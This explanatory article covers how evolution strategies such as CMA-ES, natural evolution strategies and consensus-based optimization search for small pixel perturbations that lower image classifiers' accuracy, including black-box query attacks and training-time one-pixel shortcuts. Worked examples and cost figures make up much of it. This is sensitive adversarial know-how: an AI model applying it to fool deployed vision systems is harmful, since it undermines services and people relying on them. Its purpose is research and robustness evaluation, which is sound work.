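# Evolution strategies such as CMA-ES for finding small image perturbations that lower a classifier's accuracy

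## Small perturbations and the ways they can lower accuracy

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one category from a fixed list. Slight changes to the pixels, even ones a person can hardly see, can make it return the wrong category. An evolution strategy can find such changes by sampling a batch of candidates, scoring each one, and sampling the next batch near those that scored best. CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) also uses the scores to work out which directions are worth sampling. Many other methods instead follow the gradient, which is computed from the network's internal weights and gives the rate at which the output changes with each pixel value.

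### From pixels to a label

A colour image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel is three numbers, for red, green and blue. Many experiments in this field use CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes such as planes, cats and trucks. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), which includes an early test of CMA-ES on CIFAR-10, lists 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, so the classifier receives 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Image files often store each number in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 gives a scale from 0 to 1, on which the smallest step is 1/255, or about 0.004.

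For each image, the network returns ten scores, one per class. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (Roith, Bungert and Wacker, 2026) treats the scores as probabilities that sum to 1 and takes the class with the highest score as the label. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the network labels correctly.

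The classifier's scores hold more information than its label. Suppose a photograph of a cat scores 0.6 for cat and 0.3 for dog, and a small change to its pixels brings these to 0.5 and 0.4. The label is still "cat" and accuracy is unchanged, but the image is closer to being misclassified, and a search that uses the scores can build on that change. The search ranks candidates by a number called fitness, which in this example could be the dog score or the negative of the cat score.

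### Budgets: how small is small

A perturbation is the change added to an image's pixel values, so that the classifier receives x + δ instead of x. A long search produces too many candidates for a person to inspect, so researchers replace "too small to notice" with a numerical limit. The most common is the L-infinity limit, written ε (epsilon), which caps the change to each value. On CIFAR-10 the customary cap is 8/255, or about 0.031. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses this cap for its public leaderboard of attack-resistant networks. A red value of 120 can then become anything from 112 to 128, and the same cap applies to the image's other 3,071 values. Each value has up to 17 possible settings, so the number of permitted images can be as long as 3,780 digits.

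Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why such tiny changes matter using a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If every value moves by ε in whichever direction raises the sum, the sum rises by ε × m × n, where n is the number of values and m is the average size of a weight. For a CIFAR-10 image and an ε of 8/255, that is about 96m. Each value moves by only about 3% of its range, but the sum changes as much as if 96 values of average weight had moved across their full range. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear, are close enough for the same thing to happen.

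The small changes have to align with the weights, however, because the effects of random ones mostly cancel out. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared purpose-built perturbations with random noise on handwritten digits. The purpose-built perturbations, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced small classifiers to zero accuracy on the altered digits. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but still left 51% accuracy. The search therefore has the difficult task of finding the right direction among 3,072 dimensions.

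A few-pixel budget, also called an L0 budget, limits how many pixels change but not how much each one changes. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) tested budgets of one, three and five pixels. A one-pixel candidate consists of five numbers, two for the position and three for the new colour. On a CIFAR-10 image that gives about 17 billion possibilities, which is too many to try one by one but far fewer than under an L-infinity budget. Goodfellow's argument about many small contributions is little help here, since one pixel contributes only three terms to the sum. A one-pixel change can succeed only where the output depends heavily on a single spot, or where the image is already close to the border between two classes.

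The L-infinity budget allows a small change to each of the image's 3,072 values, while the few-pixel budget allows a few pixels to change to any colour. Each budget therefore allows some changes that the other forbids, and a network that withstands one kind of change may well fail under the other.

Even within one kind of perturbation, the size limit varies a good deal, so a success rate means little without it. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) used a limit of 0.05 on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The RobustBench leaderboard's limit there is 4/255, less than a third as much. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, complain that researchers still tend to test attacks of this type with large limits, on small networks that have no defences.

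### Which accuracy falls, and on which images

At least three different undertakings go under the description of lowering a classifier's accuracy with small perturbations.

A training-time perturbation is a change to the images a network learns from. Chaudhury and Yamasaki (2020), in *Investigating Generalization in Neural Networks under Optimally Evolved Training Perturbations*, altered a few pixels in every training image, using one pattern per class, and left the labels correct. They then trained a network on the altered images and tested it on clean ones. What falls is the clean accuracy of the network that comes out of training, on test images that nobody has touched. Their search maximises

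R_clean(h*) − R_perturbed(h*), where h* is the classifier with the lowest error on the perturbed images

and R is an error rate. The second term matters. Without it, a pattern that merely prevented the network from learning anything would score just as well, whereas the aim is a network that does well on its own training data and badly everywhere else. A shortcut is the likely mechanism: a dot in a fixed place for each class is easier to learn than the shape of a truck, and clean test images have no dots. Other papers call such data unlearnable examples. The person who makes them need not be an attacker in the usual sense. In *Reversible Unlearnable Examples* (2026) the purpose is copyright protection, so that others gain nothing by training on the images.

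A test-time attack changes an image shown to a network that has already been trained. It cannot lower clean accuracy, because the weights and the clean images stay the same. It lowers robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still labels correctly after an attack within a stated budget. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong label chosen beforehand. Each CIFAR-10 image has nine possible wrong labels. Su and colleagues ran a targeted attack for each of them and counted the untargeted attack as successful if at least one of the nine worked.

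Perturbed images that fool a trained classifier may not mislead a network trained on them, and vice versa. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) recounts that researchers trained networks on images made with 20 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack when gradients are available. These images failed to mislead the networks, and misleading them took 250 steps. A popular method for making unlearnable examples does the opposite of a test-time attack. It adds noise that makes each image easier to classify correctly, until the training error is close to zero and the network has nothing left to learn.

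A universal perturbation is a single pattern meant to cause errors on many images. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a vector v of limited size such that x + v gets a different label from x for most images x. They computed v from 10,000 images and tested it on 50,000 others. Here too, the network is already trained and its accuracy on clean images doesn't change. Accuracy falls on the perturbed images, including those not used in the search. The patterns that Chaudhury and Yamasaki used also recur across many images, but they affect the network during training and are absent from the test images.

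The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks on training data as "poisoning" and attacks on the inputs of a deployed model as "evasion". Its taxonomy also lists control of the training data and control of the test data as separate attacker capabilities. Under this taxonomy, a universal perturbation is a form of evasion.

### Success rates and robust accuracy

Strictly defined, robust accuracy is the share of images that the network labels correctly under every perturbation in the budget. Croce and colleagues point out that computing this exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which makes it impractical for large ones. An attack may miss some failures, so the measured figure is an upper bound, and a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. The leaderboard therefore runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier attacks failed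 to get misclassified.

Papers on attacks more often report a success rate, which adds up to 100% with robust accuracy only if the network has perfect clean accuracy. The top network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard in 2021 had a clean accuracy of 92.23% and a robust accuracy of 66.56%. It misclassified 33.44% of images under attack, but it had already misclassified 7.77% without an attack. The attacks therefore turned 25.67% of all images from right to wrong, or about 28% of those the network had originally classified correctly. Djilani and colleagues define success as any change in the predicted label, which would give a figure between 25.67% and 33.44%.

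Other papers define a successful attack differently. Ilyas and colleagues use targeted attacks, so they count an attack as a failure if the image gets a wrong label other than the target. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use the fooling rate, which is the share of images whose label changes after the perturbation. Because this rate compares the network's new label with its earlier one, it includes images that were misclassified to begin with.

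### What the attacker has access to

An attacker with white-box access has the network's weights and can use them to compute its gradients. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit images and receive scores, and each image submitted counts as one query. A search with 50 rounds of 100 candidates uses 5,000 queries. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) treats the two conditions as ends of a scale, on the grounds that an attacker with unlimited queries would eventually know the classifier's behaviour completely.

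Papers use different terms for how much an attacker knows about the target model. Roith and colleagues write "open-box" and "closed-box". Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, use "black-box" for attacks prepared without knowledge of the model and note that some papers say "semi-black-box" when the attacker uses any information about it. Su and colleagues call their own attack semi-black-box, although it needs only the class probabilities. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends listing what the attacker knows, such as the architecture, weights and training data, as well as whether the attacker can query the model and what kind of output it returns.

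A search depends heavily on the kind of output the classifier returns. Ilyas and colleagues distinguish three restrictions and give a commercial example of each. First, queries may be limited in number or cost money. Clarifai, which sold an image-screening service, charged about $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500, so a million-query attack would cost about $2,400. Second, the service may return scores for only the top few classes, as Google Cloud Vision did. Third, it may return only labels, as Google Photos did, which makes a candidate that nearly changes the label indistinguishable from one that has no effect.

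### Reasons to search without gradients

The plainest reason to use evolutionary search is that the network's owner withholds the gradients. Companies seldom release the weights of the services they sell. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a main attraction of evolutionary methods, which need only a fitness value for each candidate. An alternative is the transfer attack, in which the attacker trains or borrows a substitute network, attacks it using gradients, and hopes the result also works on the target. Evolutionary search doesn't depend on a perturbation transferring between networks, but it requires more queries to the target.

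Gradients can also be available but useless to an attack. Some networks round their inputs to a few levels before processing them, so an infinitesimal change to a pixel almost never has an effect and the gradient is zero almost everywhere. An evolution strategy compares candidates a finite distance apart, so it can still detect changes in the output when pixels cross a rounding threshold. Croce and colleagues exclude networks with zero gradients from their leaderboard because gradients cannot guide an attack on them. They also remark that gradient-free attacks do not perform as well as gradient-based ones, so a network may withstand an evolutionary attack and still be vulnerable to small perturbations. Gradients are also less helpful when an attack may change only a few pixels, because the choice of which pixels to change is discrete and a gradient describes only the effect of small changes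 in value.

CMA-ES is also convenient when the perturbations are applied to training images. To score one candidate, Chaudhury and Yamasaki train a network from scratch on the altered images and then measure its error on clean ones. Computing an exact gradient of that score would require backpropagating through every step of the training run. CMA-ES needs only the final score, but each candidate requires a training run, whereas a test-time attack would need only a query. Gradients can still be used for this problem, and much of the work on unlearnable examples does so by replacing the nested optimization with a simpler objective.

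### From 2013 to the first evolutionary attacks

Szegedy and colleagues described and named adversarial examples in neural networks in December 2013. They used a gradient-based optimiser to look for the smallest change that would produce a chosen label. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues introduced a method that takes a single gradient step, and universal perturbations appeared in 2016. In October 2017, Su and colleagues changed single pixels with differential evolution, a population search that makes new candidates from existing ones. Two months later, *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (2017), an early version of the work by Ilyas and colleagues, introduced an attack that uses a natural evolution strategy, which estimates a gradient from random samples weighted by their fitness. CMA-ES attacks on trained networks appeared in 2019, in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial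 Examples* (January) and *Evolution Attack On Neural Networks* (June). Chaudhury and Yamasaki applied CMA-ES to training images in 2020.

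## How CMA-ES searches

CMA-ES grew out of a much simpler search, the (1+1) evolution strategy ((1+1)-ES), which keeps one current point and tries one random change at a time. Rechenberg, Devroye, and the pair Schumer and Steiglitz introduced it independently, according to *Linear Convergence on Positively Homogeneous Functions* (2013). Like the (1+1)-ES, CMA-ES draws candidates from a Gaussian distribution around the current point and adjusts the width of that distribution as it searches.

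### The (1+1)-ES and the one-fifth rule

Let m be the current perturbation, a list of n numbers, and let f be the fitness, which the search is designed to minimize. For an attack on a trained network, f could be the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes, so the predicted label changes once f drops below zero.

In each round of the (1+1) evolution strategy, as described in *Global Convergence of the (1+1) Evolution Strategy* (Glasmachers, 2017), the algorithm draws a list z of n independent standard normal numbers and forms one candidate, x = m + σz, where m is the current point and σ is the step size. If f(x) ≤ f(m), the candidate replaces m and σ grows by a factor of exp(c₊). Otherwise, m stays the same and σ is multiplied by exp(c₋), which shrinks it because c₋ is negative.

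The usual settings keep σ steady when one candidate in five succeeds, which requires c₊ + 4c₋ = 0. For example, a success might multiply σ by 1.5 and a failure by 0.904, so one success and four failures leave it unchanged. On a smooth slope, very short steps succeed about half the time but gain little, so σ should grow when the success rate is high. Very long steps overshoot and mostly fail, so σ should shrink when the rate is low. Glasmachers notes that without such adaptation, the search can be as slow as pure random sampling.

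The (1+1)-ES checks only whether each candidate is better or worse, and uses the same σ in every direction. That is wasteful if f depends strongly on some pixels and hardly at all on others.

### One generation of CMA-ES

CMA-ES draws a batch of λ candidates and can stretch the distribution they come from. The formulas and default settings below come from *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (Hansen, 2016), a tutorial by one of the algorithm's inventors.

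CMA-ES draws candidates from a normal distribution N(m, σ²C), where m is the centre and σ sets the overall width. The n × n covariance matrix C sets the shape. Its diagonal entries control how widely each variable varies, and the other entries control which variables tend to change together. C starts as the identity matrix I, so the candidates initially spread equally in all directions.

A toy problem with two pixel values shows each step in numbers. Let f(x) = 1 − 2x₁ − x₂, with m = (0, 0), σ = 0.1 and C = I. The default batch size is 4 plus the whole part of 3 ln n, which is 6 for two variables. Each candidate is

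x = m + σy, with y drawn from N(0, C).

Suppose the six draws come out as follows, sorted by fitness:

| Draw y | Candidate x | f(x) | Rank | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.4, 0.3) | (0.14, 0.03) | 0.69 | 1 | 0.637 |
| (1.0, 0.6) | (0.10, 0.06) | 0.74 | 2 | 0.285 |
| (0.2, 1.1) | (0.02, 0.11) | 0.85 | 3 | 0.078 |
| (0.5, −1.2) | (0.05, −0.12) | 1.02 | 4 | 0 |
| (−0.8, 0.9) | (−0.08, 0.09) | 1.07 | 5 | 0 |
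| (−1.1, −0.6) | (−0.11, −0.06) | 1.28 | 6 | 0 |

Only the better half gets a positive weight. The weight for rank i is proportional to ln((λ+1)/2) − ln i, and the weights add up to 1. Recombination then moves the mean to the weighted average of the selected candidates:

⟨y⟩ = Σ wᵢyᵢ and m ← m + σ⟨y⟩.

Here ⟨y⟩ is (1.192, 0.448), so the new mean is (0.119, 0.045) and f at the mean falls from 1 to 0.72. With these draws, the step is within 6 degrees of the direction of steepest descent, (2, 1). The selected draws share a useful component, while their other components partly cancel in the average. Hansen measures the effective number of candidates in the average as μ_eff = 1/Σwᵢ², which is 2.03 here.

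The step size depends on an evolution path, a running sum of recent moves in which older moves gradually fade:

p_σ ← (1 − c_σ)p_σ + √(c_σ(2 − c_σ)μ_eff) · C^(−1/2)⟨y⟩

σ ← σ · exp((c_σ/d_σ)(‖p_σ‖/E‖N(0, I)‖ − 1)).

The factor 1 − c_σ makes older moves fade from the path. The square root scales the new move so that, if selection were random, the path would settle to the length of a standard normal draw. C^(−1/2) undoes the stretching of the distribution, which makes lengths comparable in all directions. The second formula compares the path's length with that expected length, and d_σ damps the resulting change in σ. σ grows when the path is longer than expected, because successive moves pointed the same way and could have been longer, and shrinks when the path is shorter, because the moves cancelled each other.

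In the example, c_σ is 0.446 and d_σ is 1.446. The path starts at zero and becomes (1.41, 0.53). Its length is 1.51, which is longer than the expected 1.25, so the step size grows by 6.5%, to about 0.107.

A second path does the same for the shape, this time without C^(−1/2):

p_c ← (1 − c_c)p_c + √(c_c(2 − c_c)μ_eff) · ⟨y⟩

C ← (1 − c₁ − c_μ)C + c₁p_cp_cᵀ + c_μ Σ wᵢyᵢyᵢᵀ.

The full algorithm pauses the path p_c while σ is growing very fast. In the formula for C, the first term keeps most of the old matrix. The second, the rank-one update, adds variance along the path. The third, the rank-μ update, adds variance along each of this generation's selected draws. Hansen keeps both updates because yyᵀ is the same for y and −y, so the rank-μ update loses the sign of each draw, and the path is needed to capture whether successive moves agreed in sign.

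With c₁ = 0.155, c_μ = 0.058 and p_c = (1.57, 0.59), the diagonal entries of C change from 1 and 1 to 1.26 and 0.86, and the off-diagonal entry changes from 0 to 0.17. The round cloud becomes an ellipse about 1.3 times as long as it is wide, with its long axis roughly along the direction that gave better results. The next six draws come from this ellipse, centred on the new mean.

This calculation and the short program that Hansen prints both leave out the negative weights that the full algorithm uses by default. It gives these weights to the worse half of the batch when updating C, which reduces variance along directions that turned out badly.

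In the long run, C should match the curvature of f. If f is a long narrow valley, the best C is proportional to the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, because sampling with that C is equivalent to searching a round bowl with a round cloud of samples. Hansen compares this to quasi-Newton methods, which build the same matrix from gradients. *Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy without a matrix* (2026) describes C as reaching this state after a period of stabilization, and follows its eigenvalues in a run with 30 variables, far fewer than an image has.

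### Why only ranks matter

These formulas use the fitness values only to rank the candidates, so replacing f by its logarithm, or by any other increasing function of f, leaves every later step unchanged. This is useful with classifiers, whose probabilities can cluster near 0 or 1. CMA-ES ranks candidates that score 0.999998 and 0.999999 for the correct class just as it ranks candidates that score 0.4 and 0.6, provided the computer stores enough digits to tell the scores apart.

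Ranking also limits the damage from a single bad measurement. Suppose noise made the second candidate in the table score −1000 instead of 0.74. It would move to first place and swap weights with the candidate above it, and f at the new mean would be 0.73 instead of 0.72. A score of 0.68 would have had the same effect. If the weights were proportional to the scores, that one candidate would have determined the whole step.

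Noise larger than the real differences between candidates scrambles their order. This can happen with training-time perturbations, because two training runs on the same images can end at different accuracies. Hansen acknowledges that the path-length rule fails to find nearly optimal step sizes when the fitness is very noisy. According to *The Modular CMA-ES* (de Nobel, Vermetten and colleagues, 2026), both noise and variables that have no effect on f can make σ too small and end the search prematurely. An image may well contain many pixels that have no effect on f. The usual remedy is a larger batch, which requires more computation per generation.

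CMA-ES doesn't need a numerical score. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, human participants looked at a batch of altered images and picked those that most resembled the original, and CMA-ES used their picks as its selected candidates. About ten batches were enough to find a misclassified image. A drawback of relying on ranks is that a candidate far better than the rest gets no more weight than one that is only slightly better.

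### Natural evolution strategies and the gradient

A natural evolution strategy (NES) starts from the same Gaussian cloud but uses the scores themselves. By convention it maximises, so let g = −f. Instead of raising g at a single point, it raises the average of g over the cloud,

J(m) = E[g(m + σξ)], with ξ drawn from N(0, I).

J can have a gradient even if g is known only through queries. Write π(z) for the density of the cloud, so that J is the integral of g(z)π(z). Only π depends on m, and ∇π = π∇log π, so the gradient of J is the average of g(z)∇log π(z) over the cloud. For a Gaussian of width σ, ∇log π(z) is (z − m)/σ², which equals ξ/σ. Therefore

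∇J(m) = (1/σ) · E[g(m + σξ)ξ],

and the average over N sampled candidates estimates it. Each candidate pulls the mean towards itself in proportion to its score. The word "natural" refers to a correction for the way in which the distribution is parametrised. Here the correction only multiplies the gradient by σ², which gives the update

m ← m + (ησ/N) · Σ g(m + σξᵢ)ξᵢ, where η sets the step length.

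For small σ, this approximates an ordinary gradient step. A Taylor expansion gives g(m + σξ) = g(m) + σ∇g(m)·ξ, plus an error of order σ². Multiplied by ξ, the first term averages to zero because ξ is as likely to point in any direction as in the opposite one. The second averages to σ∇g(m) because the components of ξ are independent and have variance 1. The expected move is therefore ησ²∇g(m), plus a smaller error.

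With larger σ, the update follows the slope of a blurred version of g. This slope can guide the search on networks that round their inputs, as long as the cloud of samples is wider than the rounding step.

The first term vanishes only on average, so it can distort the estimate from a small batch. The true gradient of g is (2, 1), but the six draws in the table give an estimate of (−0.20, −0.93), which points the wrong way. The draws happen to be unbalanced, and the constant part of g multiplied by that imbalance outweighs the signal. Subtracting the batch's average score from each score first gives (1.68, 0.80), which is nearly the right direction. Mirrored sampling, one of the options that de Nobel and colleagues describe, also fixes the problem by evaluating −ξ as well as ξ for every draw, so that the constant parts cancel exactly.

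CMA-ES is closely related to natural evolution strategies (NES). Akimoto and Hansen (2019), in *Diagonal Acceleration for Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategies*, explain that its updates partly coincide with natural-gradient steps on the mean and covariance. According to de Nobel and colleagues, xNES, a version of NES that also adapts its covariance, amounts to CMA-ES without the evolution paths. The NES used for attacks on images is simpler. It keeps the size and round shape of its sampling distribution fixed and updates only the mean.

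### Consensus-based optimization

Roith and colleagues, in work first released in 2025 and revised in September 2026, connect NES to consensus-based optimization (CBO), which came from a different branch of mathematics. CBO keeps a set of candidates, or particles, and computes a weighted average of them called the consensus point:

c = Σ xᵢexp(−αf(xᵢ)) / Σ exp(−αf(xᵢ)).

With α = 0, the consensus point c is the plain average of the particles, and with very large α it is close to the best particle. Every particle drifts towards c and receives random noise that grows with its distance from c, so particles explore widely when they are far away and move less as they get closer.

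CBO becomes very similar to an evolution strategy if the particles jump all the way to c in one step and the noise has the same size for all of them. Each round then samples new points from a Gaussian centered on c and takes their weighted average. This variant, called consensus hopping, resembles recombination in CMA-ES with C fixed at I, except that the weights depend on the scores rather than the ranks.

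Roith and colleagues prove that, for a smooth f and suitably scaled settings, both NES and consensus hopping take a gradient step of size τ with an error of order τ^(3/2). With gradually shrinking steps, both come arbitrarily close to points where the gradient is zero. The proof does not cover the original CBO, whose particles keep separate positions. In the experiments, NES and consensus hopping performed almost identically, but CBO often performed differently.

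The theorem assumes infinitely many samples, and the paper leaves the finite case open. This is a serious restriction for images. Even if f is exactly linear and its constant part has been removed, an estimate from 50 samples over 3,072 variables typically lies about 83 degrees from the true gradient. Such a step still makes some progress, and the errors of successive steps partly cancel, but one update with 50 samples follows the gradient much less closely than one step of a white-box attack.

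Proofs for finite batches exist under other restrictions. In *Linear convergence of evolution strategies to local minima*, Gissler (2026) studies a strategy with recombination and step-size control whose cloud stays round. If it starts close enough to a local minimum with a small enough σ, then with high probability its distance to that minimum shrinks exponentially. The minimum need not be global, and f may have many others. The theorem requires f to curve upwards in every direction around the minimum. The raw scores of many image classifiers do not curve this way, because their networks are piecewise linear. Gissler leaves extending the proof to covariance adaptation for future work and describes evolution strategies as particularly competitive in small and moderate dimensions.

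### Thousands of variables

C is symmetric, so it has (n² + n)/2 distinct entries. The table gives this count for a CIFAR-10 image, a coarse 50 × 50 grid that an attack can stretch over a larger photograph, and a 299 × 299 pixel photograph. Each has three colour channels, and the storage figures assume 8 bytes for every entry of the full matrix.

| Variables | Separate entries in C | Storage |
|---|---|---|
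| 3,072 | 4,720,128 | 75 MB |
| 7,500 | 28,128,750 | 450 MB |
| 268,203 | 35,966,558,706 | 575 GB |

Sampling also requires decomposing C, and the computation this takes grows with the cube of n. *A Computationally Efficient Limited Memory CMA-ES for Large Scale Optimization* (2014) describes the full algorithm as impractical for n far above 100. Today the matrix for 3,072 or even 7,500 variables fits easily into memory, and CMA-ES repeats the decomposition only occasionally, but the full algorithm remains impractical for the largest case.

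Long before memory runs out, the search runs short of information, because a few thousand queries cannot determine millions of entries. The default learning rates take account of this. Consider 400 generations of 25 candidates over 3,072 variables, 10,000 queries in all. The weights for 25 candidates give μ_eff = 7.28, and Hansen's defaults are then

c₁ = 2/((n + 1.3)² + μ_eff) ≈ 2.12 × 10⁻⁷

c_μ = 2(μ_eff − 2 + 1/μ_eff)/((n + 2)² + μ_eff) ≈ 1.15 × 10⁻⁶.

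Each generation therefore replaces about 1.36 millionths of C. After 400 generations, new information makes up 1 − (1 − c₁ − c_μ)^400 of the matrix, or about 0.054%, and the rest is still the initial identity matrix. Raising the new share to 63% would take about 736,000 generations, or 18 million queries. The default negative weights don't change the scale of these figures, because they remove about as much variance as the positive weights add.

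The 0.054% describes the matrix as a whole, and a single direction can change faster. The path p_c is a long vector when n is large, so if successive moves point in similar directions, the rank-one update keeps adding variance along nearly the same line. Hansen reports that on cigar-shaped functions, where the fitness changes far more slowly along one direction than along all the others, the number of evaluations needed to learn a nearly optimal C grows only in proportion to n. By a rough estimate from the same defaults, a direction favoured in all 400 generations would gain about 10% in variance, or 5% in standard deviation, so even this best case hardly changes the candidates.

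Recombination, by contrast, takes full effect in every generation, and it can find a good direction with a round cloud of candidates, without learning any covariances. On a linear slope with 25 candidates over 3,072 variables, one generation moves the mean about 1.24σ in the useful direction and about 20.5σ sideways, or about 87 degrees off course. The useful parts add up over the generations, while the sideways parts are random and mostly cancel. After 400 generations at constant σ, the mean would have moved about 496σ in the useful direction and 410σ sideways, only about 40 degrees off course. An actual attack will do worse, because the slope of a real network changes as the mean moves and a budget limits how far each pixel can go.

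Step-size control adapts at an intermediate speed. Its path has a memory of about 330 generations at this scale, so σ can respond within the run, though slowly. Even if the path had zero length throughout, σ would fall only to about 30% of its initial value in 400 generations, so the initial choice matters a good deal. Hansen suggests 0.3 times the width of the search range, which is about 0.019 for changes of up to 8/255 in either direction.

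At this scale, recombination and step-size control probably account for most of the success of reported CMA-ES attacks, at least when the search covers every pixel and uses the default settings. Running the same attack with the covariance matrix C fixed at the identity would test this directly. De Nobel and colleagues compared the search with and without matrix adaptation on standard test functions with up to 40 variables. On some functions with many local minima, the search did as well without adaptation, but on others adaptation was essential.

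### Diagonal CMA-ES

Diagonal CMA-ES, also called separable CMA-ES, keeps only the diagonal of the covariance matrix C. It learns a separate scale for each variable but no correlations between variables, so a CIFAR-10 image requires 3,072 numbers instead of 4.7 million. Time and memory per candidate grow in proportion to n, and the method needs no matrix decomposition.

The diagonal version has far fewer values to estimate, so its learning rates can be much larger. If they were a thousand times those of the full algorithm, new information would make up about 42% of the diagonal after the same 400 generations. Akimoto and Hansen say that learning the scales takes on the order of n evaluations, and 10,000 queries is a little over three times the n of 3,072 here. The diagonal version can therefore adapt its shape to an image within an ordinary query budget, which the full version can barely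 begin to do.

Diagonal CMA-ES cannot learn which pixels work only in combination. De Nobel and colleagues show this limitation with two test functions that differ only by a rotation. Diagonal CMA-ES does well on the one whose valleys run along the coordinate axes and badly on the other. A classifier's response to one pixel generally depends on the pixels around it, so the image problem probably resembles the rotated function to some degree. Akimoto and Hansen propose a compromise, dd-CMA, which learns the scales quickly and the correlations slowly, and slows the learning of scales once it has found strong correlations. They tested it on functions with up to 5,120 variables, more than a CIFAR-10 image has. It still stores a full matrix, so it would still need the 575 GB for a large photograph.

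## Evolving changes to training images so that the network fails on clean ones

CMA-ES can learn very little about the shape of its distribution when it searches over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. Chaudhury and Yamasaki gave it a much smaller problem, with one pattern of one, two, five or ten pixels per class. If two numbers give a pixel's position and three give its colour, one pixel for each of ten classes takes only 50 numbers.

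Each candidate requires a training run, so a thorough search would still take a lot of computation. For 50 variables, Hansen's defaults give batches of 15 candidates, and the search would need about 360 generations to replace 63% of the covariance matrix, which means training about 5,400 networks. A shorter search has to rely mainly on recombination, as an attack on a whole image does.

### Two nested problems

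The inner problem is ordinary training on the perturbed images P:

h* = arg min R_P(h), over all classifiers h that the network can represent.

The outer problem is the maximisation described earlier, with S for the clean images:

max R_S(h*) − R_P(h*), over m and Σ.

Here m and Σ are the mean and covariance of the Gaussian from which the search draws its pixel patterns.

Even if backpropagating through a whole training run were cheap, a gradient would be of limited use here. An error rate changes in jumps, as individual images go from right to wrong, and so does the position of a pixel. The search instead takes these steps in each generation:

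1. CMA-ES samples a batch of candidates, each of which contains one pixel pattern per class.
2. For each candidate, the program adds the pattern for class y to every training image labelled y, and trains a convolutional network on these images from scratch.
3. It measures the network's loss on the perturbed training images and on the same images without the perturbation.
4. It trains a second classifier, the discriminator, to tell perturbed images from clean ones, and notes its error rate ε.
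5. It combines the gap between the two losses with the score 1 − 2ε to get the fitness, and CMA-ES updates its distribution.

At the end, the program keeps the best candidate from any generation. It uses no test images during the search.

The loss in step 3 is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the network's score for the correct class. A score of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, and a score of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Unlike the error rate, the loss reflects small changes in confidence.

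The discriminator's score is 0 if it can only guess (ε = 0.5) and 1 if it makes no mistakes. Chaudhury and Yamasaki take this term from the theory of domain adaptation, which studies how well a classifier trained on one kind of data works on another. A theorem there gives an upper limit on the error on the new data, which is the sum of the error on the training data, a measure of how different the two kinds are, and terms for sample size and model complexity. Making the clean and perturbed images easier to tell apart raises this limit. They hoped the extra signal would reduce the number of generations needed.

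A higher limit allows more errors but does not cause them. Suppose every training image, whatever its class, had a white dot in the same corner. The discriminator would detect the dot easily, and the candidate would get the maximum score on this term. But the dot would be unrelated to the label, so the network would still have to learn what the objects look like. The search must therefore rely mainly on the loss gap to find changes that cause errors. The paper does not report a search without the discriminator, so it does not show how much the discriminator helps.

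The printed formula for the loss gap also has a sign problem. It subtracts the clean loss from the perturbed loss, so a successful candidate gets a negative gap but a higher discriminator score. Neither maximising nor minimising the sum of the gap and the score would serve both aims. This is probably a misprint, since test error rose over the generations on both datasets for which the paper plots it, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing).

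### Why a pixel can replace the object

A dot that marks the class is a shortcut, an easier cue than the object itself. Once a network detects the dots reliably, the training loss and its gradients are close to zero, so little pushes the weights towards features that would also work on clean images.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, explain the problem in terms of information. Applied to a dot and a shape, the rule they use is

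I(label; dot, shape) = I(label; dot) + I(label; shape | dot).

Here I measures how much information one variable provides about another. With ten equally common classes, the label contains log₂10, or about 3.32, bits of information. A dot that identifies the label provides all of them, so the last term is zero. The shape is as informative as before, but it adds nothing to the dot, and cross-entropy does not reward a network for using redundant evidence.

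In one experiment, a single pixel was added at the left edge of each MNIST training digit, with its position indicating the digit. A standard residual network made no errors on the training images but misclassified 73.8% of test images without the pixel. An invertible network, which preserves all the information in its input, misclassified 57.1% of them when trained with ordinary cross-entropy. Its error fell to 34.7% with a modified loss that penalised the network if a second classifier could predict the label from the part of its output that the main classifier ignores. This penalty pushed the network to use the digit's shape as well, so reliance on the pixel depends partly on the training objective.

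In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) show more directly that a network can classify images by the pixel instead of the object. They trained ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10 images with one altered pixel each, then swapped the alterations between images. The network gave the label indicated by the pixel in 72.43% of cases, compared with 9.82%, about chance, for a network trained on clean images. Before the swap, the clean-trained network classified 99.52% of the altered training images correctly, so the objects were still recognisable.

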